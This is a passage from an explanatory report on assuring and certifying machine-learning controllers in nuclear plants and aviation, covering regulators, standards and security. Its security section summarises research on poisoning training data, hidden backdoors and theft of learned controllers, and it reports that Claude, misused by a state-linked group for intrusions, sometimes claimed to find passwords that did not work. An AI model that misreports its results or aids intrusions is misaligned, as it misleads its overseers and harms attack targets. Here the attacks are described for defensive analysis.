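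Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), two inspectors and an outside expert spend a week at the plant and examine three critical systems, concentrating on what has changed. This takes about 70 hours, or 45 if the operator runs a realistic test of its own defences. Among other things, inspectors consider whether a device could cause an unplanned shutdown. The feedwater network could, but because they examine only three systems, they might never examine it.

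The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the agency's cybersecurity programme fundamentally robust, but NRC inspectors have found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022. Until 2025, inspections took place every two years and included two outside experts. The NRC made inspections less frequent and cut the number of outside experts to one after a 2025 executive order told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Eight of its 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors have less than a year's experience.

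IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones and sets a security level for each, based on the kind of attacker it must resist. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled, highly motivated people with extensive resources. Common Criteria is used more often for firewalls, smart cards and similar products than for controllers, but a plant may depend on such products to keep intruders out.

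All four schemes were developed for conventional software. The NRC has sought research on whether its security controls adequately address risks specific to AI, such as tampering with models and poisoning their data, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NRC Targets AI and Nuclear Cybersecurity in New Small Business Solicitation*.

### What a learned controller adds

An intruder can attack the computer that runs a neural network in all the usual ways. The intruder can also attack the network itself in ways that have no equivalent in conventional code, starting with its inputs. In 2019, Yize Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that they could push forecasts of electricity demand up or down by altering only the temperature data, without knowing how the forecasting model worked. In their simulations of a power system, the false forecasts raised costs and caused customers to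 lose power.

Formal verification helps here more than testing does. A proof that the feedwater network never closes the valve at high steam flow covers every reading in the stated range, including any an attacker would pick. The proof can't help if the readings are false, because the network may respond correctly to a reported water level that differs from the real one.

An attacker can also corrupt the data before training. In 2021, Moshe Kravchik, Battista Biggio and Asaf Shabtai studied neural networks that monitor industrial sensors for signs of attack. Operators often retrain such detectors on recent data because plants change. In the study, false readings from compromised sensors during retraining taught the detector to overlook a later attack, both in synthetic data and in data from real equipment. The feedwater operator's plan to retrain as the steam generators age has the same weakness.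 A protected set of test cases that recent plant data cannot alter would catch some of the damage.

Hidden triggers, or backdoors, are harder to find. Yue Wang and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train controllers for self-driving cars with backdoors that responded to particular traffic patterns. In simulation, the backdoors reduced performance in normal traffic by at most 1%. When one of those patterns appeared, the car caused a traffic jam or hit the vehicle in front. Such a controller would almost certainly pass an acceptance test that samples ordinary traffic.

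Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal to someone who can only run the model. Access to the weights improves the tester's chances, but the same work describes models whose backdoors escape that inspection too. A buyer therefore needs evidence about who trained the network, on which data and on which machines, as well as test results.

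Theft makes several of these attacks easier. Kangjie Chen and colleagues (2021) copied reinforcement-learning controllers by watching their behavior in simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They then used the copies to find inputs that misled the originals, and succeeded more often than without the copies. The operator of the feedwater network should therefore protect its operating records as well as its weights file.

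An attacker who replaces that file can change what the valve does without touching the certified program. In 2017, Luis Garcia and colleagues altered the built-in software of a commercial controller on a power-grid test bed. The controller then sent harmful commands while showing operators the readings they would expect during normal operation. A digital signature lets the controller reject a file from an unknown source, but it doesn't guarantee that a known source hasn't been compromised. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed a properly signed update that contained malware.

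Most of these researchers worked in simulation or with recorded data, so they showed that the attacks are possible but not how often they would get past a plant's other defences. American nuclear plants isolate their critical digital systems from the internet, which blocks the easiest routes of attack. Designers of new reactors may give up some of that isolation to save on staff. The NRC's *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, a staff presentation, warns that remote access and autonomous operation could jeopardise security that relies on a defended perimeter.

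### When a patch reopens the safety case

Security engineers want to fix a known flaw within days, before someone exploits it, but safety engineers want to know what else the fix will do. Both are right, because an unpatched controller is open to attack and a hurried patch can introduce a fault into every copy of the controller at once.

In aviation, a major change requires more evidence and closer review than a minor one. EUROCAE (2024) said that the guidance on classifying security changes needed improvement, and that manufacturers needed to know the minimum work required when a change exposes an older aircraft to new threats. The revised standard, EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), added a questionnaire for assessing the effects of a change. According to Papageorgiou's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS)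 Standards" published* (2026), EASA's guidance still recognised the earlier edition in July 2026.

If a security flaw makes an aircraft unsafe, regulators can order a fix through an airworthiness directive, as they would for a cracked part. Canada did so for some Bombardier aircraft in January 2025. The FAA sent its own order directly to owners and operators, then adopted it as a final rule in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The fix was to fit locks to network connections. Blocking access is often quicker than changing certified software because it leaves the flight functions unchanged.

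Nuclear operators have a similar option. When someone reports a vulnerability, the NRC lets them use other security controls instead of installing a patch immediately, if those controls reduce the risk enough. Before making a modification, they must evaluate its effects on security under the eCFR rule, in addition to the safety screening under section 50.59.

Medical regulators allow faster patching. The FDA lets manufacturers release most routine security patches without a new submission. The European version of Common Criteria, in use since 2025, lets a laboratory evaluate a manufacturer's patching procedure in advance, much as the FDA approves a change plan for a machine-learning model. These arrangements suit patches that don't change a product's main function.

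Changing a neural network's weights to repair a fault usually affects more than that fault. If engineers discover that certain readings make the feedwater network close the valve, they can patch the surrounding program to reject those readings. Retraining the network to handle them correctly could alter its behaviour everywhere else, and much of the earlier test evidence would no longer count. A plant with a conventional backup can disconnect the network the same day and assess the new version without time pressure. That may be the best security argument for keeping the old controller, because an operator that has removed it must either run a vulnerable network or shut down.

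### Attackers with AI

Britain's National Risk Register for 2026 warns, in its entry on malicious attacks against civil nuclear sites, that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to attempt (Pashby, 2026, *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*). EDF, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, replied that the scenario in the register is not a safety accident. In the scenario, a plant stops normal operation while investigators confirm that its critical systems are unaffected.

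Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, told the same reporter that newer tools such as Anthropic's Mythos put infrastructure at greater risk. His company sells protection against such attacks, but AI developers have also published evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. The group was spying rather than trying to operate plant equipment, but a saboteur often has to begin the same way, by getting into the company's network.

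The Common Criteria evaluation method shows how such help can undermine an existing certificate. Evaluators score an attack by adding points for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The table scores an invented attack on a firewall, using the points from version 3.1 of the method.

| Factor | Expert without AI | Less skilled attacker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five months: 15 | Two weeks: 2 |
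| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Access to the product | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Knowledge and equipment | Public and standard: 0 | Public and standard: 0 |
| Total | 22 (high) | 6 (basic) |

A laboratory that knew of the attack in the middle column could still certify the firewall as resistant to attackers of moderate ability. If the same flaw scored six points, the firewall would fail at every level. Nobody has measured a reduction of exactly this size. The firewall would be the same in both cases, and its certificate could have years left to run.

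American nuclear rules assume a limited attacker for a different reason. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) refers to the design basis threat's focus on "non-state actors". Section 50.13, a separate regulation, exempts operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because national defence is the government's job. The British register lists attacks on civil nuclear sites under state threats. If AI gives a criminal group some abilities that only governments used to have, the type of attacker becomes a poor guide to what a plant has to withstand.

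Some members of the RTCA meeting questioned a draft method for airlines that rates the likelihood of a threat by attackers' present capability and ignores how technology might develop. RTCA gave as one reason that airlines have to repeat the assessment every six months. That is a reasonable justification for an airline, but a much weaker one for an aircraft design that may stay in service for 30 years or a nuclear plant that inspectors visit every three years.

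AI can also help defenders find flaws before a product goes on sale. It can't send a command through a relay that has no network connection. But if attackers and defenders both find more flaws, manufacturers will have more patches to issue, and regulators will have more changes to assess.

### The gap in aviation's machine-learning standard

The first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983, aviation's planned standard for machine learning, won't deal with these attacks. SAE International and EUROCAE listed information security as outside its scope in August 2025. In July 2025, their working group had approved a subgroup to find out what existing security guidance lacks for AI. The Aerospace Industries Association noted the new subgroup in its annual report and wrote that in aviation's discussions of AI, "cybersecurity needs more attention".

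EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the subgroup's report on security and the main standard as drafts, both with a target date of 31 December 2026. It gives no document number for the report.

EASA's rulemaking has the same gap. Its proposed AI rules did not cover cybersecurity when the agency briefed the RTCA meeting in December 2025, though it was considering how to add security checks on training data. Until one of these efforts produces guidance, a manufacturer that wants to certify a learned function can use DO-326A to protect the computer that runs it, but has to propose its own way of showing that nobody has tampered with the training.

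## What will aviation authorities accept from machine learning today?

Aviation authorities want learning assurance, which means planned activities that give confidence developers have found and corrected the errors in a model's data and training. Evidence that nobody tampered with the training is not enough, because it does not show that the training worked. Under EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and work well enough on data it has not seen before (generalisation) and under noise or unusual conditions (robustness).

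### From requirements to a deployed model

Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera and a neural network to read taxiway signs and warn pilots who are about to enter the wrong runway. Pilots also have charts and instructions from the control tower, so engineers might class a missed warning as a major failure, which would make the software level C.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of increasingly large parts. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W in a project whose report was published in March 2020. The first V produces and checks a trained model, and the second turns that model into software or hardware for the aircraft and checks it again.

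The work begins with requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs. Here, that would include the code that crops the camera image and perhaps a rule that the network must read the same sign in several frames before a warning sounds. The requirements would state how many signs the system must read correctly, from what distance and in which conditions, for example at night and in rain but not in snow. Those conditions form the operational design domain.

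Developers then decide what counts as good data, collect it and check it. They divide the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set for the final check. If frames from the same taxi run ended up in both the training and test sets, the test would mostly measure what the model had memorized, so a careful developer would reserve all the images from some airports for the test set.

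EASA numbers its objectives, using the prefix DM for data management and LM for learning management. The table lists the main ones that Bezzecchi and colleagues discuss.

| Objective | What the developer must do | For the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Confirm that the images include wet signs at night and that each label matches its sign |
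| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data | Count misread signs at airports the network has never seen |
| LM-03 | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them | Record the software and computers used for training |
| LM-04 | Give a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data | Calculate the highest plausible error rate in service |
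| LM-06 | Document any conversion of the model and show that it does no harm | Test the version with rounded weights |

LM-04 is hard to meet in a useful way. For a finished network tested on fresh data, N in the earlier generalisation formula is 1. With 10,000 independent test images, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. A network that misread 1% of the test signs might therefore misread up to 2.2% of similar signs in service. The calculation doesn't cover an airport whose signs look unlike any in the test, so the checks on the data matter as much as the measured error rate.

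Robustness needs separate tests under conditions such as dirt on the lens, glare or a sign half hidden by a truck. EASA also wants pilots to get enough explanation to judge a warning while taxiing, and engineers to get enough technical detail to find out why the network gave it. The system should record data as well, so that accident investigators can see what the camera captured.

Converting a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer can change which images it reads correctly without changing its overall score. Suppose the trained network reads 9,900 of 10,000 test signs correctly, and so does the version with rounded weights. The rounded version may still misread 40 signs that the original read correctly, and correctly read 40 others that the original misread. If the 40 newly misread signs were all wet ones at night, pilots would get fewer warnings when they most needed them, so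 developers should compare the two versions image by image. DO-178C and DO-254 apply as usual to the separate pieces of software and hardware, but tests of those pieces can't show that the deployed model still behaves like the trained one, so developers also have to repeat the comparison in the complete system.

None of this traces individual weights in the network to requirements. EASA's newest guidance treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for that link, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post about the guidance's opening chapters. The proxy is weaker than a direct link. It can show that the developers considered wet signs at night, but only testing or proof can show that the network reads them correctly.

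### A standard that is still a draft

The joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE has been turning this process into a standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, for aircraft and the ground systems that manage air traffic. According to the two organizations' August 2025 presentation, the first issue will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and stay frozen in service. Developers start with the ordinary hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the network's assurance level is above C.

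The group says these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They also reflect a lack of consensus, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The ban on reinforcement learning applies at every level, so a controller trained like the feedwater network would fall outside the standard even if its failures were harmless.

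Progress has been slow. In 2022, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk about a case study, noted that no recognised means of compliance existed even for low-criticality machine learning. The first SAE ballot held by the group drafting ED-324 closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The group then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a group meeting on 7 December.

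A companion report of worked examples has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. This delay may affect manufacturers more than a few months' delay to the standard, because the report is meant to show how to apply the process to different functions. EUROCAE also expects a report on reinforcement learning in June 2027, but it will be a gap analysis of what the standard lacks. Guidance on reinforcement learning has to wait for a second issue of the standard.

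Even after the standard is published, each authority must recognise it before manufacturers can rely on it, as with DO-178C. EASA is mainly concerned about whether the standard will be ready in time for the agency's own rules. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, and to reflect experience from a wide range of companies.

### EASA writes the framework first

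EASA began with general guidance and is now converting it into rules. It sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without a person, and these levels are separate from assurance levels. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four AI levels.

| AI level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data after a flight |
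| 1 | Helps a person to perceive or decide | Reading taxiway signs and warning the pilots |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing the aircraft while the pilots watch |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Choosing a landing site for a cargo drone |

EASA's first concept paper covered only AI level 1 (Aviation Today, 2021, on the preview). Issue 02, published in March 2024, added level 2. The concept papers are not binding, and EASA describes Issue 02 as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, so a company that wants a learned function approved in Europe has a good idea of what the agency will ask for.

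Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will at first reject any machine-learning constituent containing items at assurance level A or B, and accept only supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service. A manufacturer can't avoid the restriction on levels by assigning the network a lower one simply because it is part of a larger system. EASA intends to revisit both restrictions as assurance methods improve.

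EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It would turn the general framework into detailed specifications that also meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. Until EASA completes both steps, manufacturers have to negotiate project by project.

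The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stored facts and rules) and AI level 3. The consultation closed on 12 August. According to mefby, the new issue divides level 3 into systems that a person can take over remotely when alerted and systems with no person involved. It also considers ready-made language models, but only for functions of limited criticality.

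Its most contentious idea may be "net safety benefit". A conventional hazard assessment covers the effects of a function's failure but not the accidents the function prevents. As mefby describes the proposal, a function that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and an internal board would judge each case.

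If the reduction counted towards the limit at level C, some functions now at level B could qualify. The sign reader might be one of them if it prevented many more runway accidents than its false warnings caused. But the manufacturer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much service experience, and would have a commercial reason to overestimate it. Boeing's hazard classification of MCAS also rested on an untested assumption.

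### The FAA learns from individual projects

The FAA started later and has written no general rules for machine learning. According to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), the agency hired Trung Pham as its chief scientific adviser on the subject in June 2022 and began writing a roadmap in May 2023. The roadmap, published in August 2024, sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA wants to keep its existing safety process wherever that works and to begin with frozen models in low-criticality functions. It suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

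Aviation authorities can keep the existing process without keeping all the existing evidence. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". When current guidance doesn't cover something, the FAA and the applicant work out an answer in an issue paper, which records the question and the agreed way to show compliance.

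The best-known case is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude for an aircraft. A conventional algorithm can do this, but it takes a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion, which put the function at level D. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a 2025 conference panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path, Autonomy Global reported. Collins worked on it with the FAA for more than a year.

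Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, and explained how the company had collected the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also gave test results showing that the network was accurate and reliable enough for its job. The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements just because the network was part of a larger piece of software.

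This was an advance because it showed that a neural network can meet current regulations, but it was close to the easiest possible case. At level D, DO-178C requires no code coverage or low-level requirements, so several steps that don't work for neural networks don't apply. The network also replaced an algorithm that could supply the right answer for any flight. Collins could therefore, in principle, generate as many test cases as it liked, whereas the developers of a sign reader would have to photograph and label signs.

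### Should regulators judge the process or the model?

The two authorities disagree about what the best evidence is. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how developers work and says too little about the finished model. The agency wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, then show that the deployed system meets them. For the sign reader, these characteristics would include how closely its readings match the labels, what error rate to expect in service, and how confident the developers can be in that rate. They would also include how much a small change in the image alters the result, whether the data cover the whole operational design domain, and what the network does outside that domain.

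The working group also describes its draft as performance-based in its presentation, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. The FAA's argument is sound for levels C and D, where developers can measure most of what matters. At levels A and B, testing can't show that failures are rare enough, so regulators would need other evidence. In conventional software, much of that evidence comes from the development process.

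The FAA has also funded research by Paul, Prince and colleagues that applies an approach called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps an aircraft line up with a runway. Instead of completing a long list of activities, a developer argues that the specified behaviour is what the users need, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. The third claim is still the hardest to show for a neural network.

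Disagreement between the authorities costs manufacturers money, since most aircraft need approval in both the US and Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that duplicated certification could make machine learning uneconomic. They want the FAA and EASA to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to align their approval routes for new technology and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems. The June agreement commits them to talks and regular reviews, but not yet to a common method for machine learning.

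### What has been approved so far?

The Collins issue paper settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but equipment that contains the function needs its own approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named the likely candidates as a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Neither EASA nor a manufacturer appears to have announced such an approval by early December 2026. Level D is therefore the highest level at which an authority is publicly known to have accepted a way of certifying a neural network.

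Companies are developing more ambitious functions. Joby Aviation uses machine learning for three perception tasks in its autonomous flight system: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. It uses conventional methods for the rest of the system. Joby's aircraft has stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway.

A learned flight controller for an airliner would exceed several present limits. A wrong command could destroy the aircraft, so the controller would need level A, two steps above the current limit. Its developers would probably want to use reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes. Because the controller would act by itself, it would be at AI level 2 or 3, for which EASA has guidance but no rules in force.

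Machine learning is closer to acceptance in light aircraft. For the smallest single-engined aeroplanes, the FAA's long-standing guidance accepts level C software even where a failure would be catastrophic, partly because affordable equipment can prevent many of the accidents that kill private pilots. A frozen network trained by supervised learning could in principle control such an aircraft without exceeding level C, for example by imitating a conventional autopilot. Its developers would still have to show that it was safe, and they would need a reason to prefer it to the autopilot.

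### Is the limit at level C too strict?

One argument for the limit is that the requirements DO-178C adds above level C, stricter code coverage and more independent checking of the design, reveal little about a neural network. There is no agreed replacement for them. Statistical evidence also becomes impractical at about this point. The table shows this for a system that runs silently on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, assuming that each flies 3,000 hours a year and that no failures occur.

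| Level | Target per flight hour | Hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

An assurance level is not a failure rate, so this is only a rough guide. It also suits the sign reader better than a flight controller, whose full effect can't be observed unless its outputs are used. But a manufacturer could plausibly test a level C function against its target before relying on it, though it could not do this for a level A function.

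Critics of the limit reply that it treats all neural networks alike. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verification tools to establish what advice small networks inspired by ACAS X could give, then calculated every way an encounter between two aircraft could develop. The networks were provably safe as long as the aircraft moved within stated bounds. Looser bounds allowed some dangerous encounters, and Julian showed how to modify the controllers to restore the guarantee. The same limit applies to a sign reader with millions of weights, for which no comparable guarantee could be given.

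Some engineers go further. Ford, for example, sees no need to "reinvent assurance". Judging a function purely by its behaviour works best when engineers can specify that behaviour completely, as they can for the cruise-level network.

Caution can also make flying less safe. EASA itself told the Asian and Pacific authorities that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. If a network could prevent accidents but had to meet level B, the limit would keep it off aircraft until the authorities agreed on a method, and some of those accidents would happen in the meantime.

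On balance, the level C limit is prudent for networks that interpret images but too strict for small networks whose behaviour engineers can check exhaustively or verify by proof. A better rule would depend on the evidence available for a system rather than the technology it uses. It could, for example, allow a collision-avoidance network above level C if a proof covered the whole encounter and independent reviewers had checked the proof's assumptions.

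EASA's refusal to let protections in the surrounding system lower a network's assurance level is harder to defend. Under ARP4754B, engineers can normally assign a component a lower level if independent equipment would also have to fail before a catastrophe could happen. Run-time assurance depends on the same reasoning. If EASA gives no credit for such protection, manufacturers have little reason to build it, and the agency will wait longer for the operating experience it wants before raising the limit.

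## What do nuclear, power-grid and water regulators now require of AI?

Nuclear regulators have no equivalent of aviation's limit at level C. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not ban neural networks from control or protection systems, but it has not said what evidence it would need to accept one. An applicant would have to meet the ordinary rules for digital equipment, which were not written with trained models in mind. Operators of power grids and waterworks have more freedom, because usually no authority approves their control software before they use it.

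### Levels and gaps at the American nuclear regulator

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers the fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sorts AI by how much it does without a person.

| Level | Who decides | On the feedwater system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and conventional equipment | The existing controller |
| 1: Insight | A person, with AI guidance that can't affect safety or control | A model schedules routine paperwork |
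| 2: Collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out the AI's recommendations | A model proposes a new target water level |
| 3: Operation | The AI, under human supervision | The network sets the flow while operators watch |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The AI, without relying on people | The same network runs in a plant with no operators |

Higher levels may need closer scrutiny, but the plan leaves the requirements for each level to later work. It also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A conventional protection system is automatic because it acts at limits that engineers set. In an autonomous system, training determines both when to act and what to do. If an operator replaced a fixed shutdown limit with a trained model, the plant would move from automation to autonomy, even though no person had been making the decision before.

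The NRC hired the Southwest Research Institute to examine whether its existing regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. For each guide, the institute asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide would help a reviewer evaluate it. The institute's October 2024 report found potential gaps in 71 guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of gaps, which Nuclear Engineering International explains in more detail.

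| Gap | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person will do something an AI could do |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance for judging calculations made with AI |
| Tests before and during start-up | Lists of systems to test may leave out AI |
| Habitability | Guides protect the air and radiation levels in control rooms that might one day be empty |
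| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work; this category has the most guides |
| Software for critical applications | Existing guides apply to AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve tasks for qualified professionals that a language model might take on |
| Training and human factors | Nobody has settled what operators should learn, or when an AI should hand over to them |

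The regulations are more flexible than the guides. Most require that something be done without specifying that a person must do it, and most don't prescribe a method of calculation. Nuclear Engineering International reports two exceptions, the rules for modelling emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal. Both require physics-based models, which a purely data-driven network could not simply replace.

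In November 2026, the NRC described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. That is fair in the sense that the rules rarely forbid AI, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what to submit. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who presented the gap review, called the regulations "fairly flexible" but said it is harder to verify that an AI is explainable enough to meet them. He also acknowledged in his slides that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

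The finding on software looks the most optimistic of the eight. The guides for safety software rely heavily on tracing requirements into code, and training a model breaks that step, so the "additions" may turn out to mean a different kind of evidence.

### What the NRC plans to do about it

An NRC working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It liked the other four options less: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, and writing new regulations. Industry standards scored badly because, according to Dennis, the existing ones do not readily address the gaps.

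The group recommended starting with particular uses, such as online monitoring, and letting each part of the agency choose the form of guidance that suits it. This is sensible while most applications only advise people, but it may delay guidance on control. The NRC appears to have issued no requirements specific to learned controllers by early December 2026.

Two newer NRC documents do not change this. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which the agency published in September 2025, covers the NRC's own use of AI, for example to summarise meetings and prepare inspections. The agency's website now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026. It also states that both terms mean the same technologies, so the new name does not imply a new class of system or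 new rules.

Some critics think the NRC is too relaxed about AI. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* counts four American reactors that already use AI, for purposes such as predicting maintenance needs and monitoring core temperatures. The NRC can consistently hold that existing rules are enough although none is specific to AI, because a rule that limits what a failed controller can do applies to any controller. The piece is therefore wrong to call this position contradictory, and "unregulated" is too strong for plants whose control equipment the NRC already regulates. The better criticism is that the agency has not shown how its rules would work on a difficult case.

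### Principles, event reports and a mock safety case

In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. The regulators advise developers to begin with established safety engineering, consider the people who will work with the AI, and manage the model and its data throughout its life. The principles are not binding, and although they give designers a useful list of subjects to cover, they set no thresholds.

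The NRC is now working with ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, and GRS, a German organisation that assesses reactor safety, to put principles into practice by applying language processing to regulators' work. In the American part of the project, software classifies the reports that plants file after unusual events, and experts still make the judgements. An expert can correct a misfiled report the next day, so regulators will learn little from the project about AI that controls a valve.

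The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's Regulatory Laboratory, or RegLab, came closer to an actual licensing decision. Regulators, operators and technology developers from several countries wrote a mock case for an invented but representative AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The case covered safety, security, nuclear safeguards and environmental protection, and the participants examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the report on this first cycle, published in April.

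Participants expected such a tool to detect problems earlier and cut costs. They wanted independent checks on its data, records of where the data came from, and tight limits to prevent its use outside the conditions it was trained on. They were most cautious about using it to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits.

Suppose, for example, that operators normally stop a pump when a bearing reaches 80°C, although damage begins at 95°C. If they raise the limit to 90°C on a model's advice, they give up two-thirds of the margin. Although the model only advises, protecting the pump now depends on that advice being right. For decisions like this, the participants wanted diverse safeguards, such as fixed rules or a physics model that checks the AI's answer. They concluded that explainability would not be enough for the more serious uses.

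They also saw a legal problem that has little to do with neural networks. If a regulator can see live plant data, people may expect it to act on the data, and responsibility could shift away from the operator.

RegLab is useful because it let people who normally meet as applicant and regulator disagree without a project at stake. But nobody had to sign an approval, and the participants still regarded technical justification as an unsolved problem, even for a system with no control function.

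### Britain's two kinds of evidence

British operators would have to justify a learned controller in a safety case, as they do other equipment. In its March 2026 study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard examined which characteristics of AI make that difficult. The study's recommendations are advice, not ONR policy.

Adelard expects that AI, like other computer-based systems, will need evidence of excellent production and evidence from independent checks. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a trained model. Good production works partly because developers at each stage catch mistakes from the stage before. With a neural network, developers can follow an orderly process and still be unable to tell where a mistake was introduced. AI development practice also changes so quickly that a standard for it may soon be out of date.

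Independent assessors can still analyse the program that runs the network, for example to prove that it will never crash by dividing by zero. Adelard thinks they will often have only black-box testing for the trained behaviour. That is too pessimistic for the feedwater network, which is small enough to verify formally, but reasonable for a model that processes video.

Adelard suggests treating a frozen network's failures as random. Although the network repeats its mistakes exactly, this is more practical because nobody can list the inputs that cause them.

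When an AI plans several moves ahead, its first move may look like a fault even if the plan is correct, and an operator or monitor may stop the plan halfway through. Adelard also warns that companies sometimes put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they could not realistically have spotted.

Adelard expects ready-made products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a British plant may acquire such code without asking for it. Even a conventional feedwater controller with no neural network could therefore raise some of these questions.

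### The EU's category for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, the high-risk category includes safety components used in supplying electricity, gas, water and heating, in managing road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure such as data centres.

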